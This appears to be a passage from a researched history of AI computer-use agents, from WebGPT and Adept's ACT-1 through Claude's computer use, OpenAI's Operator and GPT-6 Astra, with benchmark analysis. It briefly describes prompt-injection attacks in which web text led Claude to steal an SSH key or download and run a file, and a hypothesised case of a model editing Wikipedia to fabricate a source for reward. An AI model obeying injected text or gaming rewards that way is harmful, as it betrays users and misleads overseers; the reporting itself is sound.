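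GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it hadn't been trained on the commands. About 6,000 human demonstrations were enough to teach it, roughly 1/400 of the number DeepMind collected. The researchers then had people pick the better of two answers about 21,500 times, and trained a second model to predict their choices. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model rated highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning added little when combined with this selection method.

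Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of giving a model live access to the web. A model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and RL would reward it for doing so. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow links, but thought developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof that web access is safe. An agent with a mouse and keyboard lacks WebGPT's protection because it can fill in forms.

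### Adept and ACT-1

Adept, a start-up that launched in April 2022, wanted to build a model that could use any software. It had raised $65 million, and its founding team included seven people from Google Brain, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). David Luan, the chief executive, had led Google's work on very large models and had earlier helped release GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, also on the founding team, had helped invent the Transformer, the type of neural network behind those models.

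The founders argued that GPT-3 could write well but couldn't act on what it wrote. In a launch announcement carried by Business Wire, Luan said that general intelligence requires "Transformers that can act – not just read and write". Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) went further and equated general intelligence with the ability to do anything a person can do on a computer, which is almost how Brockman had described OpenAI's aim in 2016. Adept thought that training one model to use every available tool, API and web app was a practical way to achieve this. It also expected that within a few years people would mostly tell computers what to do in ordinary language, and that beginners could use advanced features without training.

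ACT-1, which Adept presented that September, worked through a Chrome extension. It received a prepared version of the visible page and chose among the elements on it, whereas many later systems work from a plain screenshot. In Adept's videos, it carried out a request in Salesforce, a program for managing customers, that would normally take ten or more clicks. It also worked in spreadsheets and looked up information it needed.

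The videos were thin evidence because Adept had sped them up and gave no success rates, so viewers couldn't tell how often the model failed. Reliability was important to the plan. The podcast Latent Space, which interviewed Luan, called it part of the critical path to autonomous agents, because it determines how much people will let an agent do alone.

### Language models on MiniWoB++

In 2023, researchers began giving MiniWoB++ tasks to general-purpose language models without further training. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023), Kim, Baldi and McAleer used models such as GPT-3.5, with two or three demonstrations in the prompt. The model received the page's HTML (the code that describes its contents) but no picture.

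The method made the model check its own work. To forward an email from Bob to Alice, it went through these steps:

1. The model writes a plan, looks for problems in it and writes a better one.
2. It proposes the next action, such as clicking on Bob's email.
3. It compares this with the HTML and picks out the actual element, such as the heading of that email.
4. It rewrites the action in the exact format that the harness accepts, with up to three tries.

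The last step sounds trivial, but in the simpler tasks the success rate fell by 60% without it.

On 55 tasks, this method beat every earlier system except DeepMind's agent. It also beat DeepMind's agent, by 6%, when that agent lacked its list of ready-made strings. Kim and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison because their model had to work out what to type. They used about 11,000 times fewer demonstrations per task than DeepMind did. Their model still did badly at tasks that required thinking ahead, such as tic-tac-toe, and at counting shapes, which is hard to do from HTML. They also left out some common tasks because the HTML was too long for the model.

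*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) tested an agent that used no demonstrations, on 43 tasks that suited a model working from text.

### What pretraining supplied

DeepMind's agent had to learn English from the tasks. It started with a vocabulary of 370 words and 1,000 spare slots for others, none of which had any meaning for it until training linked them to actions and rewards. The agent learned from millions of demonstrations what "forward" means in a small email program, but it could learn little from them that didn't come up in the 104 tasks.

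*Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of general data, before training for a particular job. A pretrained language model can already read instructions and has learned something about how email works and how people delete files, so demonstrations mostly have to show it the format of the commands. Nakano and colleagues called pretrained models crucial because GPT-3 could already read and summarise.

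These systems differed in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from pretraining. At Google DeepMind, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this more cleanly in *From Pixels to UI Actions* by training the same network twice on the 2022 demonstrations, once from scratch and once after pretraining on web pages. During pretraining, the network received a screenshot with parts hidden and had to predict a simplified version of the page's HTML. It learned to read text in images and recognise page elements, but it didn't practise clicking on anything.

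The network scored 66.5 out of 100 on 59 tasks with pretraining and 17.1 without it. It worked from screenshots alone, a restriction that had cut the performance of DeepMind's earlier agent by three quarters. Pretraining also helped on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left nine tasks out of training, the network scored 28.3 on them with pretraining and 7.6 without. The pretrained network scored 65.5 on the same nine tasks when it had trained on them.

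Practice also raised the score from 66.5 to 96.2, higher than the human crowdworkers' score. The program looked ahead by trying different sequences of actions, and the network then trained on the ones that succeeded. This worked because the researchers could reset the pages, generate new variations of each task and score every attempt automatically. Shaw and colleagues noted that the variations and automatic scores are unlikely to be available in some real-world settings.

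Their network had 282 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which was small even in 2023. Since a model that small can score 96.2, these short artificial tasks, whose demonstrations averaged only about three steps, can no longer separate the leading models. In *Interactive Evolution* (2024), a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 reached 100% on many of the tasks, including the one with up to 12 checkboxes, after training on its own attempts. But it scored zero at picking a date from a calendar, which DeepMind's agent had done almost perfectly two years earlier.

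Some of the remaining failures came from the test itself. The zero-shot agent's evaluation left out the terminal task because the task's imitation terminal accepted only a few simple commands, and the language model kept typing more advanced ones.

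## Anthropic's release of computer use in Claude, 2024

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer from screenshots. The company's founders were former OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who had worked on Universe. Anthropic offered computer use as a public beta, unfinished but open to any developer, through its API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing computer use* (2024), describes Claude as the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to offer computer use in public beta.

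Six companies had tried computer use before the launch, on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit, whose software builds apps for its users, was using Claude to check the apps while they were being built. A few weeks after the launch, a host of the podcast Latent Space remarked that Anthropic had "shipped Adept as a feature" during an interview with Anthropic's Erik Schluntz in Adept's former office.

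### How Anthropic trained it

Claude could already interpret images and use tools (send commands to other software in a fixed format), and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes these skills as the groundwork for computer use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the remaining step sound small in a podcast interview, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024). Claude had been able to answer questions about images since March 2024. For computer use, the images were screenshots, and the model learned to reply with a place to click or keys to press.

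To position the cursor, Claude had to count how many pixels to move it across and down. Anthropic called training for this skill critical, because language models are often bad at exact counting and can miscount the A's in "banana". In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison considered the ability to give coordinates the most important new feature. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't reliably say where in a screenshot to click, although Google's Gemini could already return a box around an object.

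Anthropic trained Claude on only a few basic programs, including a text editor and a calculator, and gave it no internet access during training. Amodei explained that a model's behavior is still changing during training, and that it could affect the real world if it were online. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other programs. It could turn a written request into a series of steps, and it sometimes corrected itself and tried again when something blocked it. When Schluntz returned from a vacation, his colleagues were saying that computer use worked. He asked Claude to play Minecraft, and it installed and opened the game.

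In 2016, Sutskever had hoped for this kind of transfer between programs. It worked eight years later, most likely because of pretraining. Amodei compared a strong pretrained model to a rocket that has reached low orbit and so has finished the most expensive part of any trip. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues supports this view, since their network did much better on unfamiliar tasks after pretraining.

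It's hard to judge how far Claude itself generalised, because Anthropic didn't publish the training data, the amount of computing power or the name of the algorithm. Claude may have learned from human demonstrations, RL or both. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for the release, covers tests and safety reviews but not how the company trained the model to use computers. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, lists the development cost and computing power as "Unknown". When an interviewer asked Amodei whether the work had required human feedback, fine-tuning or synthetic data, he said Anthropic would keep investing and expected the same techniques to keep working, but he didn't name them.

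Amodei's claim that Claude needed little extra training is therefore hard to compare with earlier work such as DeepMind's. For a company of Anthropic's size, "little" could mean a thousand examples or a million. The amount of training also does not measure the effort of finding a method that worked, which according to Anthropic took much trial and error.

### The launch score

Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop use by Xie and colleagues. The next-best system, which *Claude Controls Computers* identifies as Cradle, scored 7.7%, or 7.8% according to the launch announcement. This comparison covers only systems that worked from screenshots without also reading the accessibility tree.

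Anthropic then increased the limit from 15 steps per task to 50 and improved the prompt, which raised Claude's score to 22.0%. The model card addendum breaks the results down by type of task.

| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Daily use | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
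| Professional software | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Work across several programs | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 11.3% to 18.5%, so even its lower end is above the next-best score. The scores in individual rows are much less certain. Claude's lower score on operating-system tasks when it had more steps could easily be chance, because the percentages fit 13 and 10 successes out of 24 tasks, a difference of only three.

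Allowing more steps probably helped most with tasks that couldn't be done in 15 actions. Claude's score for office programs more than doubled, although the better prompt may account for some of that. Its score for tasks that involved several programs hardly improved, and people were more than six times as successful at them. Claude had generalised to many kinds of software, but in most of them it failed far more often than it succeeded.

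### Faults and first users

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was slow, made many mistakes, and couldn't yet attempt some common actions, such as dragging and zooming. In the launch announcement, it put this more mildly, describing scrolling, dragging and zooming as difficult for Claude. Claude also received the screen as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it missed any notification that appeared and vanished between two of them.

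Claude made two errors while Anthropic was filming its demonstrations. In one, it accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In the other, it left a coding task and began looking through photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic found both amusing and didn't say how common such errors were. The lost recording is more worrying because Claude could not recover the footage, even if it noticed the mistake in the next screenshot.

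People outside the company had mixed results. Willison's first request, to find his website and search it for pelicans, worked at once. Claude also compiled and ran small programs for him, but it failed at a Sudoku. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor with early access, asked for a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*. According to Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived*, Claude downloaded the book, looked up lesson plans and teaching standards, and filled in a spreadsheet, and Mollick found no obvious errors in it. Claude did badly at a simple computer game, where one mistake led to many more until Mollick stepped in.

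It was also expensive. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* reports that the newsletter author Azeem Azhar paid $4 for a 15-minute piece of business research. Another early user, who goes by Nearcyan, used more than 2.5 million tokens in about 15 minutes and blamed the number of images in the model's input. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the harness sends every earlier screenshot again at each step, a task of 50 steps involves

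1 + 2 + 3 + … + 50 = 1,275 screenshots

At about 1,000 tokens per screenshot, the total is nearly 1.3 million tokens for one task. A harness can avoid most of this by dropping old screenshots, but the model then loses part of its record of what it has done.

### Why Anthropic built it

Anthropic's first reason was that a vast amount of modern work happens on computers, so a model that can operate ordinary software has many more uses than a chatbot. The second was that developers had been making special tools for the model and setting up special environments where it could use them, whereas with computer use, Anthropic wrote, "we can make the model fit the tools".

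Schluntz explained the advantage with a story from Cobalt Robotics, where he had worked on robots that had to ride elevators. The company first connected its robots to the elevators through APIs, which took about six months for each new elevator manufacturer. Installing the box this required on a customer's elevator could take another six months. Eventually he gave the robot a small arm to press the buttons. The arm was slower than the API and sometimes missed, but with it the company could have a robot riding the elevators within a day.

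He expected the same trade-off in offices. A customer support team with no engineers could give Claude a browser already logged in to the team's systems and start that day. If the service proved popular, the company could later pay someone to build an API connection, which would be faster and use fewer tokens. Amodei similarly said that, in theory, computer use could do nothing that a program couldn't do through an API, but that many people can't build such a program or would take a long time to do so.

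This is a good argument for computer use as a way to get started and for the many small jobs that nobody will write an integration for, but it is weaker for work a company does thousands of times a day. A Latent Space host said that Stan Polu, of the AI company Dust, did not expect computer use to do a significant share of the work, and Schluntz agreed that high-volume jobs would tend to move to APIs.

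### The safety case for an early release

Anthropic also argued that releasing computer use early was safer than waiting. The argument depends on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company tests each model for dangerous abilities and assigns it an AI Safety Level (ASL). Higher levels require stricter safeguards. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at ASL-2, where Anthropic saw no sign of catastrophic risk.

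Computer use, in the company's view, mainly lets a model apply the skills it already has. The danger then depends on how capable the model is otherwise, and Anthropic went through three kinds of danger in turn:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Clicking adds little if the model lacks the knowledge to help.
- **Hacking.** A novice could use Claude to run hacking scripts through a graphical interface, but someone who needs that much help probably doesn't know enough to pose an extreme threat.
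- **Autonomy.** Anthropic tested for this through software engineering, which depends little on using a screen.

In a future model at ASL-3 or ASL-4, however, computer use could make dangerous skills easier to apply. Anthropic therefore thought it better to find the problems while the stakes were low than to first add computer use to a much more dangerous model. Amodei said in the same interview that he would not be surprised if a model reached ASL-3 in 2025.

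Anthropic took some precautions. It offered computer use first to developers rather than consumers, and its demonstration ran in a sandbox, a separate environment without access to the user's files. It trained classifiers to flag misuse. With a US election two weeks away, it steered Claude away from posting on social media and registering web domains. Nearcyan, who spent eight hours getting Claude to order lunch, found it more resistant than the previous version to logging in to accounts and buying things. The US and UK AI safety institutes and METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model before release. According to the AI Agent Index, however, these outside testers did not say whether it was fit to release.

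Outsiders found problems quickly. Jeffrey Ladish, who leads the AI safety group Palisade Research, reported on the first day that his team had found a way to steal a user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger put a line on a web page telling the computer to download and launch a file, and Claude did so. Both were examples of *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly treats text in a page or file as an instruction.

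These attacks only partly support Anthropic's argument. It is better to discover them on a weak model in a sandbox than on a strong one with access to someone's bank account. But Anthropic already knew about prompt injection and warned about it at the launch, so the attacks showed only how easy it was. Anthropic learns more from a release than from private testing only if outsiders try things its own testers wouldn't, and the lessons help later only if stronger models have the same problems.

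### Did the release speed up the race?

The main objection is that an early release encourages competitors to hurry and users to adopt a technology before it is safe. Axios wrote that Anthropic had got ahead of OpenAI even though it presented itself as the more safety-conscious company. According to Axios, both companies increasingly agreed that the way to make AI safe was to release it quickly to developers and the public. Axios added that staying focused on safety would get harder as AI became more of a race.

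In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's position reasonable. He argued that a sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use computers, and that many people won't believe AI can do something until it does. He still thought it was weird for Anthropic to be the first. Nearcyan guessed that Anthropic's motives were mixed, including competition, money, and the wish to have outsiders look for flaws.

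Ladish was concerned about the clear path from this release to agents that are smarter than people and have access to everyone on the internet. He was not worried about Claude 3.5 itself and didn't say that companies should hold such products back. Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* criticised Anthropic for releasing the tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it. It also noted that Anthropic had kept Claude offline during training for safety reasons, yet allowed it online in the beta.

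Some people at OpenAI apparently had doubts too. Landymore, in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was holding back its own agent because of prompt injection. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. This second-hand account of a competitor's views deserves some caution, but it suggests that a leading lab could have chosen to wait.

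It is harder to tell whether the release made other companies move faster. Casey Newton of Platformer counted Anthropic as one of dozens of companies building agents. Microsoft announced ten new automations for its business software on the same day, and Salesforce's agents were due the following week. Most of these products didn't work from a screen as Claude did, but they show that companies were already rushing to build agents. OpenAI was also working on similar technology, so Anthropic's release can at most have led OpenAI to launch sooner, and nobody has shown that it did.

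Schluntz said that people very quickly modified the demonstration so that Claude could run on their own desktops, outside the sandbox and without its protection. Amodei warned that users couldn't leave Claude running on their computers for minutes at a time without limits. Yet Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, described giving it a complex task, going to make tea and coming back to find it finished.

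On balance, the argument for early release supports a limited beta for developers better than rapid expansion to everyone. Developers could find many of the flaws in a sandbox. Each wider release exposed more people to the same flaws, and the benefit to safety depended on Anthropic fixing them before the models became much more capable.

### Claude's computer use up to late 2026

Amodei guessed in late 2024 that models might use computers very reliably within a year, and he named 80–90% as the level to aim for. Progress was fast but fell short of that. In February 2026, when Anthropic bought the computer-use company Vercept, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on OSWorld, about the same as humans. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, also describes large gains in computer use for a smaller model that Anthropic did not consider to be at the frontier.

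In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude operate users' own computers, something it had avoided in the original demonstration. Small (2026) explains in *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer* that Claude first looks for a direct connection to a program such as Slack or Google Calendar, and clicks through the screen only if there isn't one. It asks for permission first. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but the company told users that these guardrails "aren't absolute", according to VentureBeat.

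By June, Claude's scores had reached Amodei's range. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, compared with 85.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 83.4% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on tests of computer-use safety. With several Claude models scoring so close together on OSWorld-Verified, Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, compared the later Fable 5.1 with its rivals on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks.

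## OpenAI's agents from Operator to GPT-6 Astra, 2025–2026

OpenAI released Operator, its first computer-use product, on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's beta. Operator ran on the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), a separate model that OpenAI had trained only for computer use. By September 2026, computer use was a standard part of OpenAI's general models and a main selling point of the newest one, GPT-6 Astra.

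At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use Operator. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) found its interface very similar to Anthropic's demonstration. But Anthropic had left developers to set up a computer for Claude, while OpenAI ran the browser on its own servers, so subscribers only had to type a request.

### How Operator worked

CUA combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through RL. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. RL then taught it to reason, correct its errors and cope with unexpected events. The training data included demonstrations by people solving tasks on a computer.

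Between actions, CUA wrote out its reasoning, a technique called *chain of thought*. It used the current and earlier screenshots to track its progress and choose the next click, scroll or text to type. For example, if a hotel site resets the dates when the model applies a price filter, the model can write that the dates have changed and correct them before continuing. OpenAI reported that this reasoning improved performance but gave no figure.

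The user could watch the remote browser and take control at any time. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to hand over control for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Operator took no screenshots while the user was in control, so a password typed then never reached the model. It was also supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. If the user was away, a task could stall until they came back.

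Operator had to do everything through the screen, which made some simple jobs hard. In one test, it had to find the genome of an Ebola virus in an online archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never got the letters right, because it misread or miscounted them. It also succeeded in only 10% of attempts to create a Bitcoin wallet, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI had adapted the task to a full desktop for Operator. Many failures occurred because Operator almost always read long strings off the screen instead of copying and pasting them.

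### The launch scores

OpenAI compared CUA with earlier systems that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and with earlier agents built for web browsing.

| Test | CUA | Best earlier screen-based system | Best earlier web agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena (web) | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager (web) | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

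CUA far outperformed earlier screen-based systems, but on the web it did little better than the best browsing agents. Its advance over those agents was that the same model could also operate desktop software.

OpenAI also published results for a few sample tasks, most with ten attempts each. Operator created a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist every time, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. It found a concert hall for hire in eight of ten attempts when the request gave an end time and told it to check the site's filters, and in three of ten without those hints. If the hints made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, but the result fits OpenAI's warning that reliability could depend on the wording of a request.

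### Why the two web tests differ

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working websites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. It has 812 tasks, many of which take the agent through several pages or sites. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map and add the route to a file on the code-sharing site. A program then checks the file, so the agent can complete the task in any way that works. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks in 2023.

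WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as Amazon and Google Flights. OpenAI noted that most of the tasks are relatively simple. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) describes an agent that could only run a Google search and open a result, yet solved 51 of the 100 tasks sampled. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) audited the whole test and found that about 15% of the tasks hardly require browsing. One is to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model has probably memorised.

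The live web also makes WebVoyager scores hard to compare. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed, so testers have to choose new dates. A date further in the future can require more clicks through a calendar. The results of a search for locksmiths that are open now depend on the time of day. Other tasks are ambiguous, such as an instruction to "book" a hotel that may only mean finding one.

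Grading probably explains part of the gap between Operator's scores of 87% on WebVoyager and 58% on WebArena. WebVoyager's automatic grader is a language model that reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used as this grader, agreed with human judges only 74% of the time, largely because it accepted false claims in the agents' answers. WebArena's grading programs tend to be too strict. In a comparison that Xue and colleagues cite, the programs passed 30.8% of attempts by an agent using Claude 3.7, while human judges passed 55.1%. These figures aren't for Operator, so they are only indirect evidence about its scores.

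Two later tests gave Operator much lower scores on live websites than the 87% OpenAI had reported. Akkil and colleagues rewrote WebVoyager with clearer tasks and rules, and Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. The new version was also harder because it required the agent to finish on the named website and left out some of the easy questions. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent, so they have an interest in the results.

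Xue and colleagues built a broader test, *Online-Mind2Web*, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. Human evaluators judged 61.3% of Operator's attempts successful, the best result among six agents, four of which scored around 30%. On tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, Operator reached 83.1%, close to the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. The WebVoyager score was therefore a fair estimate of Operator's performance on short web tasks, but too high for web tasks in general.

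More than half of Operator's failures on this test involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or none at all. It was better than the other agents at checking its work and correcting itself, but this took time. When it succeeded, it used 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some of the hardest tasks took up to 44 minutes.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first improved the model without changing the product much. On 23 May 2025, it replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, which it had trained to reason at length before answering (OpenAI, 2025). The new version had o3's coding ability but still had no terminal to run code in. The API version of CUA, available to developers since March, remained based on GPT-4o.

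The larger change came on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, a ChatGPT tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. Casey Chu, one of the developers, explained in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that many people had given Operator research tasks, or asked it to research a trip and then book it. Operator was poor at reading long articles. Deep research was good at that, but it couldn't fill in forms or log in to subscription sites.

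OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists the tools the new agent could use:

- a visual browser, which it operated by clicking and typing as Operator had
- a text browser, for reading pages quickly
- a terminal, for running code and working with files
- APIs and connectors, which gave it access to data in services such as Gmail and GitHub

The tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file in the browser, edit it in the terminal and open the result in the browser again. To choose a restaurant, it could read reviews in the text browser, then switch to the visual browser to look at pictures of the food and check for free tables. It no longer had to read every long string from a screenshot, a task that had caused many of Operator's mistakes.

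OpenAI trained the agent with the reinforcement learning method behind its earlier reasoning model o1. The developers gave it difficult tasks and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently. They didn't tell it when to use each tool, so it had to learn this from the rewards. Training ran on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines that accessed the internet at once, and it sometimes failed. Shi and colleagues had avoided some of these problems in 2017 by replaying saved copies of websites.

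The developers said RL needed only a tiny amount of carefully chosen data compared with pretraining. But Chu said RL could start only after the team had spent two or perhaps three years getting the model to understand web pages well enough to complete basic tasks.

Chu thought scale was the main reason computer use now worked when World of Bits had not. His off-the-cuff guess was that the new agent had used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power and training data. That figure covers both pretraining and RL, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Shaw and colleagues trained the same network with and without pretraining, and their experiment is better evidence that pretraining made a large difference.

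OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, and said it would close the separate Operator site within weeks. Some tasks now ran for half an hour or more, and Chu had just completed one that took an hour. The agent still had trouble picking a date from a calendar, which one developer called the hardest task.

### Computer use in a general model

ChatGPT agent had put computer use inside ChatGPT, but it depended on a model trained specifically as an agent. GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, was the first general-purpose OpenAI model with computer use built in. The Next Web (2026) considered this the model's most consequential new ability. A developer could now use one model to write a program, open it and click through it to look for faults.

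It could also operate a browser either by clicking on points in a screenshot, as CUA did, or by writing code for Playwright, a library of commands for controlling browsers. Code can repeat an action many times without a new screenshot for each click, while clicking still works when the code can't identify the right element.

OpenAI reported that its general model GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. Most of that increase had come before GPT-5.4. The company's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had scored 64.7%, and it reached 74.0% once OpenAI gave it screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher with the same kind of screenshots.

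The new image setting accepts up to 10.24 million pixels, enough for a full 4K screenshot (about 8.3 million). The next setting down limits the long side to 2,048 pixels, so a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen would shrink to less than 9. Early users of the API also found that clicks were more accurate with larger images. Some of the apparent weakness in earlier models' grounding was therefore due to the limited resolution of the images they received.

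On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Operator had scored 61.3% on the same benchmark about a year earlier, but OpenAI ran the GPT-5.4 evaluation itself and may have graded it differently. On WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, GPT-5.4 scored only 67.3%, even with page structure as well as screenshots, slightly above GPT-5.2's 65.4%.

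One customer tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with 73–79% for earlier CUA models, and worked about three times as fast. These figures come from a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement, so they deserve some caution. The test covered far more websites than the public tests, but the work was narrow and repetitive, which suits these models.

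### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the world's best computer use model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it could fill out forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Since starting at OpenAI in 2015, he had been thinking about an AI that uses a computer like a person.

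The clearest improvement was in grounding. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a described item in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the new model, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduces the error rate by about two thirds.

A change like this matters more in a task with many clicks. If every click were as hard as those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and one miss ruined the task, the chance of getting ten clicks right would be

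GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.769¹⁰ ≈ 7%

GPT-6 Astra: 0.927¹⁰ ≈ 47%

Real tasks require less precise clicking, because most buttons are larger and the model can often try again after a miss. ScreenSpot-Pro also doesn't test whether the model knows which button to press, so a high score doesn't guarantee that it can complete a task.

Astra was also faster. On Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, it finished 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had updated the harness in Codex, its coding agent, at the same time. The figure combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much faster the model would be in someone else's harness. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75 and earned a higher partial score, 72.6%.

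When a model runs out of room for its history during a long job, a harness usually replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can leave out why an attempt failed. Another change in Codex lets Astra keep notes instead and search the earlier history for details. Astra can also ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, whereas Operator handed over control and waited. Astra still waits for a reply on decisions with serious consequences.

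OpenAI's claim to have the best model was not fully tested at launch, because its table of computer-use results had no scores for Claude Fable 5.1, the latest Claude model listed. Astra did beat the older Claude models for which OpenAI gave results, including one that scored 87.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Astra cost developers $10 per million input tokens, four times the launch price of GPT-5.4.

OpenAI promoted Astra to businesses as a way to automate work across websites, desktop programs and internal tools without APIs. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes Astra as an alternative to building a separate connection for every application. Schluntz made much the same argument for Claude in 2024. But OpenAI's agents have used APIs alongside the screen since ChatGPT agent. When Astra launched, Forlini noted that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work.

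OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but within about a week it was offering the model in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. GPT-6.2 followed in November, with a system card dated the 17th. It comes in two versions, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both as offering better computer use at lower cost.

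### Google's parallel line

ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) notes that Google had an agent before Operator, with a limited release alongside Gemini 2.0 at the end of 2024. That agent, Project Mariner, began as an extension in the user's own Chrome browser, where the user might already be logged in to the necessary sites. Operator used a remote browser, which left the user's own free. Google later moved Mariner to remote machines too, so that it could run several tasks at once. In October 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use for developers as a separate model designed mainly for browsers, while OpenAI was moving towards a single model for browsers and desktops. OpenAI's launch table for Astra included Gemini 3.8 Flash but gave no computer-use scores for it, so the table does not show how the two companies compare on computer use.

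## How open models are trained to use computers

Anthropic and OpenAI have said little about how they train models to use computers, but other developers have published much more. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes its successor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released their recordings, code and models along with their paper, *OpenCUA*. The leading labs may train their models differently.

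All three projects started from a pretrained model that could read text and interpret images. The developers trained it first to locate items on the screen and then to imitate recordings of computer work. ByteDance then gave UI-TARS-2 a long period of practice through RL, a step OpenCUA left out.

### Finding things on the screen

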